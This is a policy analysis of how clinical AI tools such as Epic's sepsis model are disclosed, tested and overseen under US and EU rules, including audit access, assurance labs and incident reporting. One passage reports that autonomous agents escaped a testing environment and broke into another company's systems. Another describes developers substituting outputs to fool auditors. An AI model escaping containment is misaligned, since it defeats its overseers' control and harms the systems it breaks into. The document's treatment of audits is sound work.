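| Give users the source attributes of predictive tools | Removed |
| Manage the risks of each predictive tool | Removed |
| Keep the attributes and risk practices under review | Removed |
| Support other kinds of clinical decision support | Kept in a narrower form |
| Meet usability and quality-management standards | Kept |
| Meet basic privacy and security standards | Kept |

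The ban on gag clauses also seems to survive. ONC put off its decisions on information blocking (practices that obstruct access to patients' data), according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026).

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revising seven. The final rule removes only 14 and revises seven, which *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification* (Landi, 2026) calls a significant scaling back. ONC still removed the AI disclosure requirements as planned, although most people who commented on them wanted to keep them.

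### Was the disclosure worth its cost?

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while caring for patients, and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also argued that the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Nonalgorithmic quotes ONC's head, Tom Keane, as saying that certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling". At the proposal stage, ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

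The government's estimate of the savings is $1.55 billion. It treats the rule as saving $108.1 million every year from 2027, for ever, and discounts future savings at 7% a year:

$108.1 million ÷ 0.07 = about $1.54 billion

That figure covers all 21 criteria that ONC removed or revised, so the AI disclosures can account for only part of it.

The savings could still matter to small vendors. Writing 31 descriptions for each model costs about the same whether ten hospitals use it or a thousand, so a small company spends more per customer. ONC's hope for more competition therefore isn't unreasonable, but slightly cheaper certification won't make it easier for hospitals to leave Epic.

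Clinicians probably don't read the disclosures, since a nurse on a night shift has no time to read about training data, but they could still be useful to others in the hospital. Some people who wrote to ONC said the disclosures were for the teams that govern, buy and check a hospital's software. A committee might read them once, before approving a tool, and later compare them with what the tool did. Counting how often clinicians open the disclosures would not measure that use.

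If the rule had been in force when hospitals were adopting version 1 of the sepsis model, their committees would have seen Epic's AUROC range, where the tests took place and who ran them. But the main problem was how Epic defined sepsis and dated its onset, and none of the 31 attributes clearly required a vendor to publish its exact rules for either. A careful committee could have asked for them, but others might have found the figures reassuring.

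ONC's third argument is that other authorities deal with safety, but those authorities leave a large gap. Many decision-support tools fall outside FDA review, and Nonalgorithmic considers the nondiscrimination rule the only federal minimum standard left for them. Since May 2025, that rule has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. It places no such duty on vendors, and after December 28 no certification rule will require them to list a model's inputs. The nondiscrimination rule also offers no protection against a model that is equally inaccurate for everyone.

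Nonalgorithmic cites a different kind of AI as evidence that checking is worthwhile. Medicare is piloting AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. According to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians then reviewed the rest and raised the total to 84%, which means they approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not.

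The example is a stronger argument for outside checking than for labels. Medicare found the problems because it had data on how the tools performed in use. A vendor's description, written before the tools went live, might have contained nothing about those problems.

Neither side seems to have direct evidence on whether the attributes changed what hospitals bought or switched on. Hospitals' reported testing rose between 2023 and 2024, but that was before the attributes became compulsory. ONC repealed the requirement before anyone had shown whether it worked. The case for keeping it still looks somewhat stronger, because the attributes gave hospitals facts they could not easily get elsewhere, and ONC judged their usefulness mainly by the readers least likely to need them.

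### What Epic has promised and what Congress might do

On October 30, four days after the rule came out, Epic said on LinkedIn that it would keep giving its customers AI transparency documents and evaluation tools, according to Becker's *Health IT news and digital transformation trends*. One such tool, released in 2024, is open-source software that automatically collects and maps data for testing a model and includes a dashboard for comparing groups of patients, according to Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024).

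Epic's promise weakens the cost argument for the repeal, at least for the largest vendor. If Epic keeps writing the documents, the repeal saves it little beyond the work of proving compliance. Little may change for its customers at first. But Epic will be free to decide what the documents contain, and a customer that finds one incomplete will no longer be able to cite a federal requirement.

Customers of smaller vendors could lose more, because few outsiders have tested those vendors' models and a company with a tight budget has more reason to stop writing descriptions that no one requires. The EHR Association, the vendors' trade group, welcomed several of ONC's changes in its statement of October 26, 2026, but did not mention the AI disclosures. It was still evaluating the rule at the time.

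In June 2026 the federal health department reported that hospitals and doctors wanted it to coordinate AI policy across its agencies and help evaluate tools, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026). In August the FDA published a discussion paper on the "unique risks" and possible benefits of generative AI in patient care, according to *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026).

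Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups used the consultation to argue that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. Epic takes nearly the opposite position, that validation before use is the customer's job. Both sides have a point, since only the vendor can see how a model was built, but it will be used on the hospital's patients. The providers' proposal concerns medical devices, so it would not cover a chart summary or a drafted message that the FDA doesn't treat as one.

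Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana physician who chairs the Senate health committee, has released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act. According to Becker's, it would clarify whether the FDA or ONC oversees a given health care AI tool and create a way for the federal government to pay for AI-based services. Clarifying oversight would address a real problem, because each agency can now leave a tool to the other. But it would not by itself produce better evidence, because Congress could assign a tool to an agency that requires very little. The payment provision might give the government more influence if it paid only for tools with good evidence. The draft has no legal force, and its terms can change before anyone introduces it as a bill.

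### How European law differs

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as predicting or diagnosing disease in an individual patient. EU law has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. A record system that only stores and displays information isn't a device, but a module inside it can be. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the earlier law, that prescribing software was a device if it used a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses.

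The class of a decision-support device depends mainly on the harm that a wrong decision could cause:

| Possible harm from a decision based on the software | Class | Outside assessment before sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible decline in health | III | Yes |
| Serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb | Yes |
| Less serious harm from a diagnostic or treatment decision | IIa | Yes |
| Other medical software, apart from some monitoring tools | I | Generally no |

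A sepsis alert would probably belong in one of the two highest classes, because a patient can die if it misses a case. Epic's readmission and end-of-life models could well need assessment too if doctors used them to make treatment decisions. A model that predicted missed appointments purely for scheduling would not be a medical device.

The outside assessor is a notified body, an organization that a national authority has approved to examine devices. It reviews the manufacturer's technical file, quality system and clinical evidence, and can refuse a certificate. This is a stronger check than American disclosure ever was, because someone outside the company has to be satisfied before the product goes on sale. But it falls short of an independent evaluation, because the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body and usually supplies the test results.

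The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require a notified body to assess it. In practice, this covers most AI decision support in class IIa or above. The Act also lists some uses that are high-risk in their own right, including systems for triaging emergency patients. Manufacturers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. For medical devices, the notified body checks these points as part of its existing assessment.

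These duties don't apply yet. The Act's high-risk rules were due to cover the listed uses from August 2026 and medical devices from August 2027. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the rules to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The device rules also have a transition period, during which some older software that manufacturers had certified themselves under the previous law can stay on sale without a notified body's certificate until the end of 2028. To qualify, the manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 2024, and it can't significantly change the software's design or purpose in the meantime. A hospital in Europe may therefore still be using a decision-support tool that no outside body has finished assessing. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to simplify the device rules that would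 move some medical software into lower risk classes.

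## Who could do the testing, and what access would they need?

A hospital can use its own database to measure a risk score's accuracy, but explaining a bad result takes more access, which usually only the vendor can give. Hospitals without statisticians also need someone else to do the testing. The most ambitious American plan to provide it, a national network of testing laboratories, collapsed in 2025.

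### Four levels of access

| What the evaluator gets | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stored scores with their times, and patients' outcomes | Accuracy, number of alerts and warning time at that hospital | Why the model does well or badly |
| The list of inputs and the exact training label | Whether the model could be picking up doctors' suspicions, and whether vendor and evaluator measured the same thing | How much each input counts |
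| A test environment that accepts chosen inputs | How a score changes when one fact changes, and whether two versions score the same patient differently | Whether the development data were sound |
| Model weights and development data | How the model calculates, and whether the vendor's own test holds up | How the model will perform at the next hospital |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to choose inputs, run them through a system and see the outputs. White-box access adds the system's inner workings, including its weights. The paper uses "outside-the-box access" for access to material around a model, such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

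By these definitions, stored scores give an evaluator less than black-box access, because they cover only inputs from real patients. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for an audit. Most published tests of Epic's models relied on less access than that and still found large shortfalls.

### What stored scores can show

The silent trial at Mass General Brigham needed little from Epic once version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model was running. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the researchers extracted the scores, laboratory results and vital signs with ordinary database queries, and checked the queries by reading 35 patients' records.

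*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the four-system study, also used saved scores. Adding patients' age, sex, race and ethnicity made it possible to check the model for bias. The model's accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in a group, but the study found no sign of other large differences between groups. Kamran and colleagues needed only the times of doctors' orders to show that version 1 did no better than chance before treatment began. The Swiss test of the readmission model was an exception because the hospital had no stored scores, so the researchers had to calculate them from Epic's formula.

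An experiment by Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* helps explain why so little access was enough. They trained 1,650 small models on invented data, each with its own gap between the average predictions for two groups of people. They then trained an auditor program to estimate the gap. Giving a reasonably large auditor program more queries, up to 100, cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Giving it access to the model's internal calculations cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

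The gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the answer and the auditor mainly needs more of them. Sensitivity and AUROC also come from outputs, so the same reasoning should apply to a sepsis model, although the models in the experiment had only five inputs. For a sensitivity of 60%, the approximate margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ number of patients with sepsis)

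The margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way with 100 sepsis patients and about 5 with 400. Having access to the model's weights would not reduce it.

### What stored scores leave open

Kamran and colleagues suspected that version 1 relied partly on doctors' own decisions, such as giving antibiotics. Stored scores couldn't settle this, because patients who get antibiotics also tend to have other signs of illness. In a test environment, the researchers could have scored the same chart twice, with and without the antibiotic. Suppose the chart scores 4 without it, and the antibiotic has a weight of 0.7 in the formula (an invented figure):

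odds without the antibiotic = 0.04 ÷ 0.96 = 0.042

odds with the antibiotic = 0.042 × e^0.7 = 0.084

score with the antibiotic = 0.084 ÷ 1.084 = 7.7%

The patient would cross the alert threshold of 6 only because a doctor had already acted. In version 1, this input would multiply every patient's odds by the same amount. Version 2 consists of many decision trees, so the effect of one input depends on the others, and researchers would have to alter many different charts to measure it.

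A test environment would also make it easier to compare versions. Researchers in the four-system study could have run past patients' records through localized and unlocalized copies of version 2 to measure what localization added, without affecting anyone's care. They could also have tested Epic's advice to ignore some scores from the first hour by deleting the blood count from thousands of charts and measuring how much the scores changed.

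This kind of access matters even more for tools that write text, because developers can change them without notice. A hospital could keep a fixed set of invented charts, each containing facts that a good summary must mention, and run them through the tool again after every update.

An evaluator with a model's weights and development data could repeat the vendor's original test. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors can also use this material to trace a fault to a development decision. An evaluator could check, for example, whether Epic's end-of-life model fitted the data from its original hospitals too closely. Epic may not have the weights to share for tools built on another company's language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.

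Deeper access also helps when an evaluator can't be sure the outputs are genuine. In another experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor program given only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance at detecting these substitutions, however many queries it had. On average, its AUROC rose by 0.08 with access to the model's raw score, and by about another 0.11 with access to all the internal layers. Hospitals have less reason to worry about faked outputs, because the scores they would analyze are the ones that trigger alerts on their own wards. The risk would be greater if the vendor ran the test environment and sent back the results.

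### Why vendors limit access

Vendors have reasons to refuse the deeper kinds of access. Goyal and colleagues list trade secrets and privacy as companies' main objections. They also note that outsiders can work out a model's design or extract its training data even with plain queries.

With a model as simple as version 1, copying would be easy. Its formula can be rewritten as:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

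Here p is the predicted risk. Raising x₁ by one unit changes the left side by b₁, so a competitor who could choose the inputs could recover every weight with one more query than there are inputs, or somewhat more if the model rounds its scores. Version 2 would be much harder to copy. Epic therefore has a legitimate reason to control who uses a test environment, but that doesn't justify keeping accuracy figures private, because nobody can rebuild a model from its AUROC.

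Privacy is a good reason to protect development data, which are the records of patients at other hospitals. Security seems a weaker reason to restrict access to a sepsis score than to a powerful general-purpose model, since a thief could do little harm with a sepsis score.

Casper and colleagues describe ways to give auditors access without handing over the model. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock version and then submit them to run on the real model on the company's servers. They could also work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites, and follow confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors.

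The usefulness of an on-site visit depends on what evaluators are allowed to examine and publish. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators and developers agree on access rights before a review begins, and that evaluators see as much as the developer's own senior staff doing similar work.

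### Who could run the tests

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who can hold back a result | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One academic hospital | The hospital or a research funder | The hospital | Its own patients |
| Hospitals sharing a protocol | Each hospital, sometimes with a grant | Each hospital, for its own data | Several kinds of hospital |
| Assurance laboratory | Vendors, hospitals or donors | Depends on its contracts | Many hospitals, but not each one's patients |
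| Government body | Taxpayers | The agency and its political leaders | Potentially the whole country |

Academic hospitals have done most of the published testing because they have both the records and the researchers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a similar pattern across AI, with auditing concentrated in well-resourced places. In hospital AI, this concentration leaves out many of the small and rural hospitals that most need the results. The ban on gag clauses probably covers accuracy results, so whether to publish them is mainly up to a hospital's own management.

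A group of hospitals can test a model in more varied conditions without pooling patient records. In the four-system study, each system analyzed its own patients by the same rules, and the researchers then combined the results. Under this arrangement, a hospital that objects to the findings can withdraw its own results but can't suppress the others'. Every site still needs someone who can run the analysis. A shared protocol would reduce the work for a small hospital if a larger partner wrote the code and helped it map its data.

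Epic's *Cosmos License Agreement* (2025), in the version for a health system in North Carolina, bars outsiders from using Cosmos, Epic's pooled database, without the company's consent. Nobody may take data out of it. Hospitals that contribute data may run research with their own money and publish the findings. Research with outside funding needs Epic's approval, although there is a faster route when governments or charities pay for all of it.

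The licence also bars users from identifying the organizations in the data and from publishing market comparisons of them. A study could perhaps report how a model performed at 200 unnamed hospitals, but patients couldn't learn from it how the model performed at their own hospital. Evaluators would also need the model's past scores, and the licence doesn't guarantee that Cosmos contains them. Epic can record users' searches and can end a hospital's access with reasonable notice. Cosmos could therefore be useful for research, but evaluators who rely on it would depend on the company whose model they are testing.

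Government bodies could require more access than a hospital can negotiate, and they don't need the vendor's money. The Veterans Health Administration's comparison of AI scribes shows that a public health system can run a demanding test, though the comparison didn't name the vendors. NIH, the main federal funder of medical research, ran a pilot on AI assurance with MITRE, a nonprofit that operates federal research centres. The pilot covered AI in research, so it isn't a federal testing service for hospitals.

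### What happened to the assurance laboratories

In late 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) proposed a national network of independent assurance laboratories that would test AI before hospitals bought it. CHAI is a nonprofit whose members include hospitals, technology companies and patient groups. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* reported that the results would appear as report cards in a public registry. The registry could have made it much harder for a vendor or hospital to hide a bad result.

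Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that Duke, the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins were among the founding health systems that pledged $1.25 million. Some startups agreed to share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. Republican lawmakers and the investment firm a16z objected to the influence of companies such as Google and Microsoft, which might have gained a say in which smaller rivals could enter the market. Others worried about intellectual property if academic hospitals, some of which develop AI themselves, ran the laboratories.

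In October 2024, CHAI (2024) proposed draft rules for certifying laboratories. Within days, about 80 people from its member organizations were still discussing who the main customers would be and how laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest (Fierce Healthcare, *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs*). They also had not settled who would pay or how poorer hospitals would get the results.

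CHAI dropped the network in early 2025. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, told Fierce Healthcare that the idea was a misstep because hospitals turned out to care more about monitoring AI tools once they were in use. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. That expense is a good reason to help hospitals with monitoring, but it also strengthens the case for sharing the cost of the first test.

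One project did resemble the original plan. In May 2025, CHAI announced a partnership with BeeKeeperAI, which runs models on de-identified patient data in a secure environment. The medical schools of Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta supplied the data, and the first tests were to cover heart failure models. The service could not provide local validation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*.

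This is a serious limitation for Epic's second sepsis model. Thresholds differ so much between retrained copies that a hospital couldn't use a laboratory's test of one copy to set the threshold for its own. Central testing is better suited to models that stay the same everywhere, as version 1 did. A laboratory with data from several hospitals could have found version 1's weaknesses before hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

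CHAI also lost the federal government's support. The Biden administration had promoted the laboratories, but in October 2025 the Trump administration's deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, said of CHAI that "they don't speak for us" and called it a potential "cartel". By then it had certified two laboratories, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. O'Neill and the head of the FDA wrote that they would not make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition.

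In February 2026, CHAI told its partner companies to stop calling themselves certified, Fierce Healthcare reports. It now offers a broader partner programme, mostly for companies that help hospitals manage AI they already use. Other groups are trying smaller versions of the laboratory idea. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a laboratory for models that predict heart disease and related conditions. UMass Chan Medical School's *The AI Assurance Lab* describes another at the school, with MITRE and industry partners.

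Any new laboratory would still need to stop its clients from influencing the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms keep companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between industry and audit jobs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) considers a shared fund that would separate those who pay from those who evaluate. If each of the 731 hospitals using version 2 of the sepsis model paid $2,000 a year, the fund would receive almost $1.5 million annually, and no single hospital or vendor would choose the testers.

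### What Epic's own testing software does

Seismometer, the open-source testing software that Epic released in 2024, works with models from any developer. Hospitals supply one table of scores with their times and another of events, such as diagnoses and treatments. According to Epic's *User Guide*, the software uses these tables to calculate AUROC, sensitivity, specificity, PPV and calibration, counting either each score or each encounter as one case. It also shows how much warning a model gave before an event.

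These calculations depend on settings in a configuration file. The guide illustrates them with a model that predicts readmission for people with diabetes:

| Setting | What it decides | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Which outcome counts | Readmission within 30 days |
| Window | How many hours of scores before the event count | 6 |
| Offset | How long before the event the window closes | 0 |
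| Aggregation | Which score stands for the whole visit | The highest |
| Minimum group size | The smallest group to include | 10 |

For a sepsis model, the offset alone could decide whether an alert counts as a success. Suppose a model scores a patient 3 at 9 a.m. and 5 at 10:30 a.m. A doctor orders antibiotics at 11:30 a.m., the model scores the patient 12 at 1 p.m., and the patient meets the definition of sepsis at 2 p.m. The alert threshold is 6. With a six-hour window and no offset, the highest score is 12, so the model catches the case. With a three-hour offset, the window closes at 11 a.m. and the highest score is 5, so the model misses it.

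According to Epic's *Getting Started*, the developer should provide much of the configuration and the hospital can modify it, so the hospital can change the vendor's choice of outcome, time window or exclusions. The software's sample data even include sepsis recorded under two definitions. But a hospital without a statistician will probably keep the settings it receives, leaving those choices to the vendor. Advice that isn't built into the software can have the same effect, as Epic's recommendation on first-hour scores did in the four-system study.

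Getting the data out can also depend on the vendor. Epic's *Integration Guide* links to the company's instructions for extracting data from its record system, but warns that readers may need a licence to open vendors' instructions. Researchers without an Epic licence can read all of Seismometer's code but may not know how to fill its tables with data from an Epic system.

Users also need to understand the default limits. The guide's fairness check uses a tolerance of 25% as an example. If the model's sensitivity is 60% in the largest group, another group passes with any sensitivity from 48% to 75%. The model could therefore miss 10 more of every 100 sepsis patients in a minority group without triggering a warning. The guide cautions that experts should interpret these comparisons.

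The guide's explanation of calibration appears to be wrong. According to the guide, points above the diagonal on a graph of observed rate against predicted risk mean that the model predicts too many cases. If the observed rate is on the vertical axis, as is usual, those points mean that the model predicts too few. A hospital that followed the explanation could conclude that its model overestimates risk when it underestimates it.

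When Epic released its open-source validation software, some people in the industry saw a conflict of interest in the company supplying the tool for checking its own products. Corey Miller, an Epic vice president, answered in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems* that the tool was "completely agnostic to any of our code". The open code supports his claim, because anyone can check the arithmetic. A hospital can use the software for an independent evaluation as long as it chooses the patients and the outcome itself and is free to publish. Duke Health and the University of Wisconsin's health system planned to study how well the software works for local testing and share the results with Epic.

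Axios reported that the first release of Epic's software couldn't test generative tools, though Epic planned to extend it to more kinds of model. The software can now chart users' ratings on a scale, such as "poor" or "excellent". But ratings can miss faults in AI text, as they did in the UC San Diego study.

### Legal protection for evaluators

People who test general-purpose AI often use an ordinary account, which the company can close. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* warns that they also risk legal threats. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that AI companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not take legal action against good-faith research in the public interest that followed established rules for reporting security flaws. A technical safe harbor would protect the researchers' accounts from closure.

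The proposal's most important condition is that the company should not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic offered researchers some protection but kept that decision for themselves. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research on generative AI's flaws from a US copyright rule against bypassing digital locks, so researchers still depend largely on each company's policy.

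Hospital researchers start from a stronger position. The ban on gag clauses already gives them some of what a legal safe harbor would, and Epic can't casually close the account of a hospital whose patients depend on the software. But the ban protects only what they say, so they could still lose access. A useful addition would be a promise that no hospital will lose its test environment, its place in Cosmos or a grant because its staff published an unfavorable result. The promise would need an outside body to settle disputes, for the same reason that the AI proposal does.

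The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by giving approved researchers a right to data. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it doesn't apply to hospital record systems. Researchers apply to a national regulator for data to study risks such as the spread of illegal content. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can object that this would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must suggest another way to meet the request.

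This route to non-public data opened only on October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, so its record is short. An older duty in the same law requires companies to let researchers use data that is already public, and companies' response to it has not been encouraging. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such access too difficult. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

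A version for hospital AI could work much the same way. An agency would approve a research question, such as why the end-of-life model does worse outside Epic's own test sites, and order Epic to provide its site-by-site results or a test environment. Epic could object to releasing the model's weights but would have to offer an alternative, such as running the researchers' analysis on its own servers. In the United States this would probably take an act of Congress, and the agency would need enough technical staff to judge whether the alternative could answer the question.

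## What should be reported publicly, and to whom?

An agency that could order Epic to release data would help researchers with one question at a time. A hospital deciding whether to switch on a tool needs results that are already published, in a form it can compare with its own patients. The main written source has been Epic's model briefs, which only customers can read.

### What the model briefs left out

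*Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 of Epic's briefs with 15 published guidelines on how to describe a prediction model. The researchers, all at Stanford, chose the briefs for Epic's most widely adopted models as of March 2021. The guidelines listed 220 different facts to report, after the researchers merged duplicates. Four reviewers read every brief, and a fifth settled their disagreements.

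At least ten of the guidelines asked for the same 12 basic facts, and every brief supplied nine of these, including the outcome, the intended use and the AUROC. But the median brief supplied only 39% of the facts that applied to its model, and the sepsis brief supplied 68 of 169. Stanford HAI's *Flying in the Dark* (2021), a university article about an early version of the study, gives the result as barely 40% of all 220 facts, which isn't quite right because 44 of them didn't apply to any of the briefs.

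The low percentage is not very damning in itself. Only a single guideline asked for 77 of the facts, and 28 were different measures of performance, many of them nearly redundant. It matters more which facts were missing:

| Fact | Briefs that gave it | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Test on outside patients | 4 of 12 | Shows whether the model works beyond its original hospitals |
| Confidence intervals | 0 of 12 | Show whether a gap between two results could be chance |
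| Calibration plot | 0 of 12 | Shows whether a 10% risk really means 10% |
| Sensitivity | 5 of 12 | Shows how many cases the model misses |
| Specificity | 1 of 12 | Needed to predict false alarms elsewhere |
| Results for subgroups | 4 of 12 | Show whether the model fails some patients more than others |
| Version of the model | 5 of 11 | Shows whether the figures describe the model now in use |

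Eight of the briefs gave a positive predictive value (PPV), but a hospital needs both sensitivity and specificity to calculate the PPV for its own patients. At most one brief gave both.

A brief could also supply a fact without revealing the problem behind it. All 12 briefs got credit for defining the outcome and for using inputs that were not part of it. The sepsis brief got this credit even though its model used medication orders as inputs and Epic had dated sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The reviewers were deliberately generous. For example, they accepted advice to contact a support representative as a description of how to test a model in a new setting. Outsiders can't check the grading, because Epic's copyright kept the reviewers from publishing the passages they graded.

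These results are out of date. Epic had last updated the sepsis brief in December 2016, according to the study's *Supplementary Online Content* (2022), so it was already old when the researchers read it. After discussing the early version of the study with the researchers, Epic added confidence intervals to its briefs, and more detail on missing data and the type of algorithm. The federal rule on source attributes later required vendors to describe any outside tests, but it has since been repealed.

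Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the count, so the quality of the current briefs is unknown. At least one gap remained after the changes, since Patel and colleagues (2026) could find no interval for Epic's missed-appointments model.

### Results in a standard form

Researchers already have a standard checklist for reporting their own studies. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out 27 items, some with several parts, for papers that develop or test a prediction model. The team chose the items after two rounds of surveys, the second with 200 participants from 27 countries. Karandeep Singh, a co-author, helped test both of Epic's sepsis models.

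TRIPOD+AI asks for much of the information missing from the dispute over the first sepsis model. A paper should define the outcome, say how and when the researchers assessed it, and state how far ahead the model predicts. It should give the dates of the data, the number and location of the hospitals, the treatments patients received, and the number of patients with and without the outcome. It should also give confidence intervals for performance figures, including those for important subgroups. A vendor can keep its formula secret, but the paper has to say so.

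The checklist is for research papers, though, and a paper could follow it and still omit what a ward manager most wants to know. The item on choosing a threshold applies only to papers that develop a model. Papers have to report differences between hospitals only if the researchers looked for them. No item covers how many alerts staff would have to answer to find one true case.

A checklist doesn't guarantee good reporting either. Collins and colleagues cite many reviews that found papers on prediction models left out key details, even though an earlier version of TRIPOD had existed since 2015. Independent researchers also leave gaps in their reporting. Patel and colleagues could tabulate results at a stated threshold for only nine of the 22 outside studies of Epic's models.

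### A register of models and versions

The public usually can't look up which AI models a hospital runs, or which versions. Jonathan Lu, the Stanford study's first author, said in the Stanford HAI article that anyone can look up the design of a Covid-19 drug trial, but "you can't do that for machine-learning models". Lu proposed a public dashboard showing what the developer of each health care AI tool had disclosed and left out.

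Existing public lists cover only part of the market, because many of Epic's models never went through FDA review. They also provide little evidence. *Availability of Evidence for Predictive Machine Learning Algorithms in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found that algorithms listed only in American or European device databases generally had less public evidence than those in the research literature. A register therefore needs to include evaluation results, or at least show when there are none.

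Lohachab, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *SMART*, built a prototype that does this. Each model gets a structured document with separate fields for the performance its developer claims and the performance someone has evaluated. Nobody can alter a document after publication, but its owner can withdraw it or link it to a successor. In their example, the document for a model that predicts flare-ups of chronic lung disease lists a claimed AUROC of 0.78, an invented figure, and marks the validated results "pending".

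That visible gap is the most useful part of the design. The prototype stores its history on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to change. A public body could do the same job more simply by archiving every version. Lohachab and colleagues tested whether the system worked but did not test whether it helped hospitals make better choices.

A register would have been useful in Houston, where Harris Health switched on version 1 of the sepsis model several weeks after version 2 came out. An entry for version 1 could have shown that Epic had replaced it and that it had performed poorly in outside tests. Harris Health may have known both facts and had practical reasons to go ahead, but its patients had no easy way to find out.

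Because of localization, one entry for "version 2" would cover dozens of differently retrained copies. Each organization would therefore need its own short entry with the date of retraining, the alert threshold and the dates when it switched the model on and off. Epic may already have much of this information. In its account of how it manages risk, Epic writes that it gathers feedback partly through "review of local intervention configuration and performance".

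### Where would a missed case show up?

Suppose a woman is in hospital with pneumonia, and her sepsis score peaks at 4. The alert threshold is 6, so no alert appears. Her nurse puts her drowsiness down to a bad night. Ten hours later her blood pressure collapses, and she dies in intensive care. A report of the missed case could go to several places:

| Destination | What would have to happen | Who would find out |
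|---|---|---|
| Epic | Staff suspect the model and tell the company | Epic, and other customers if it judges the finding significant |
| A patient safety organization | The hospital chooses to report the death | The organization, in confidence |
| The FDA's adverse-event database | Someone treats the model as a medical device that may have contributed | Anyone who searches the database |
| Nobody | No one looks up her score | No one |

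The last row is the most likely. Pneumonia often leads to sepsis, and sepsis often kills, so her death would not look like a software failure. If the hospital reviewed it, the reviewers would probably ask when she got antibiotics. They would notice the software failure only if they thought to look up a score that never triggered anything.

Even if they did, the report might not lead to action. Epic agrees with each customer on a procedure for passing on clinical risks, and then weighs an issue's impact and frequency. A single death is a serious impact, but a score of 4 isn't a malfunction, because the software worked as Epic designed it and every model misses some cases. At Michigan, version 1 would have missed 1,709 cases in less than a year, or about five a day.

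Patient safety organizations collect reports from hospitals so that others can learn from them. Under a 2005 federal law, reporting is voluntary and the reports are confidential. Confidentiality encourages candour, since a hospital needn't fear that its report will be used in a lawsuit, but it also keeps the details from patients and outside researchers.

Reports to the FDA are public. Hospitals must tell the agency and the manufacturer about deaths that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. But the FDA has never authorized Epic's sepsis model, so a hospital may not consider it a device. The hospital would also have to believe that the missing alert contributed to the death. That is hard to establish for one patient, because nobody knows whether an alert would have changed her treatment. At Michigan, 60% of the patients the model missed got timely antibiotics anyway.

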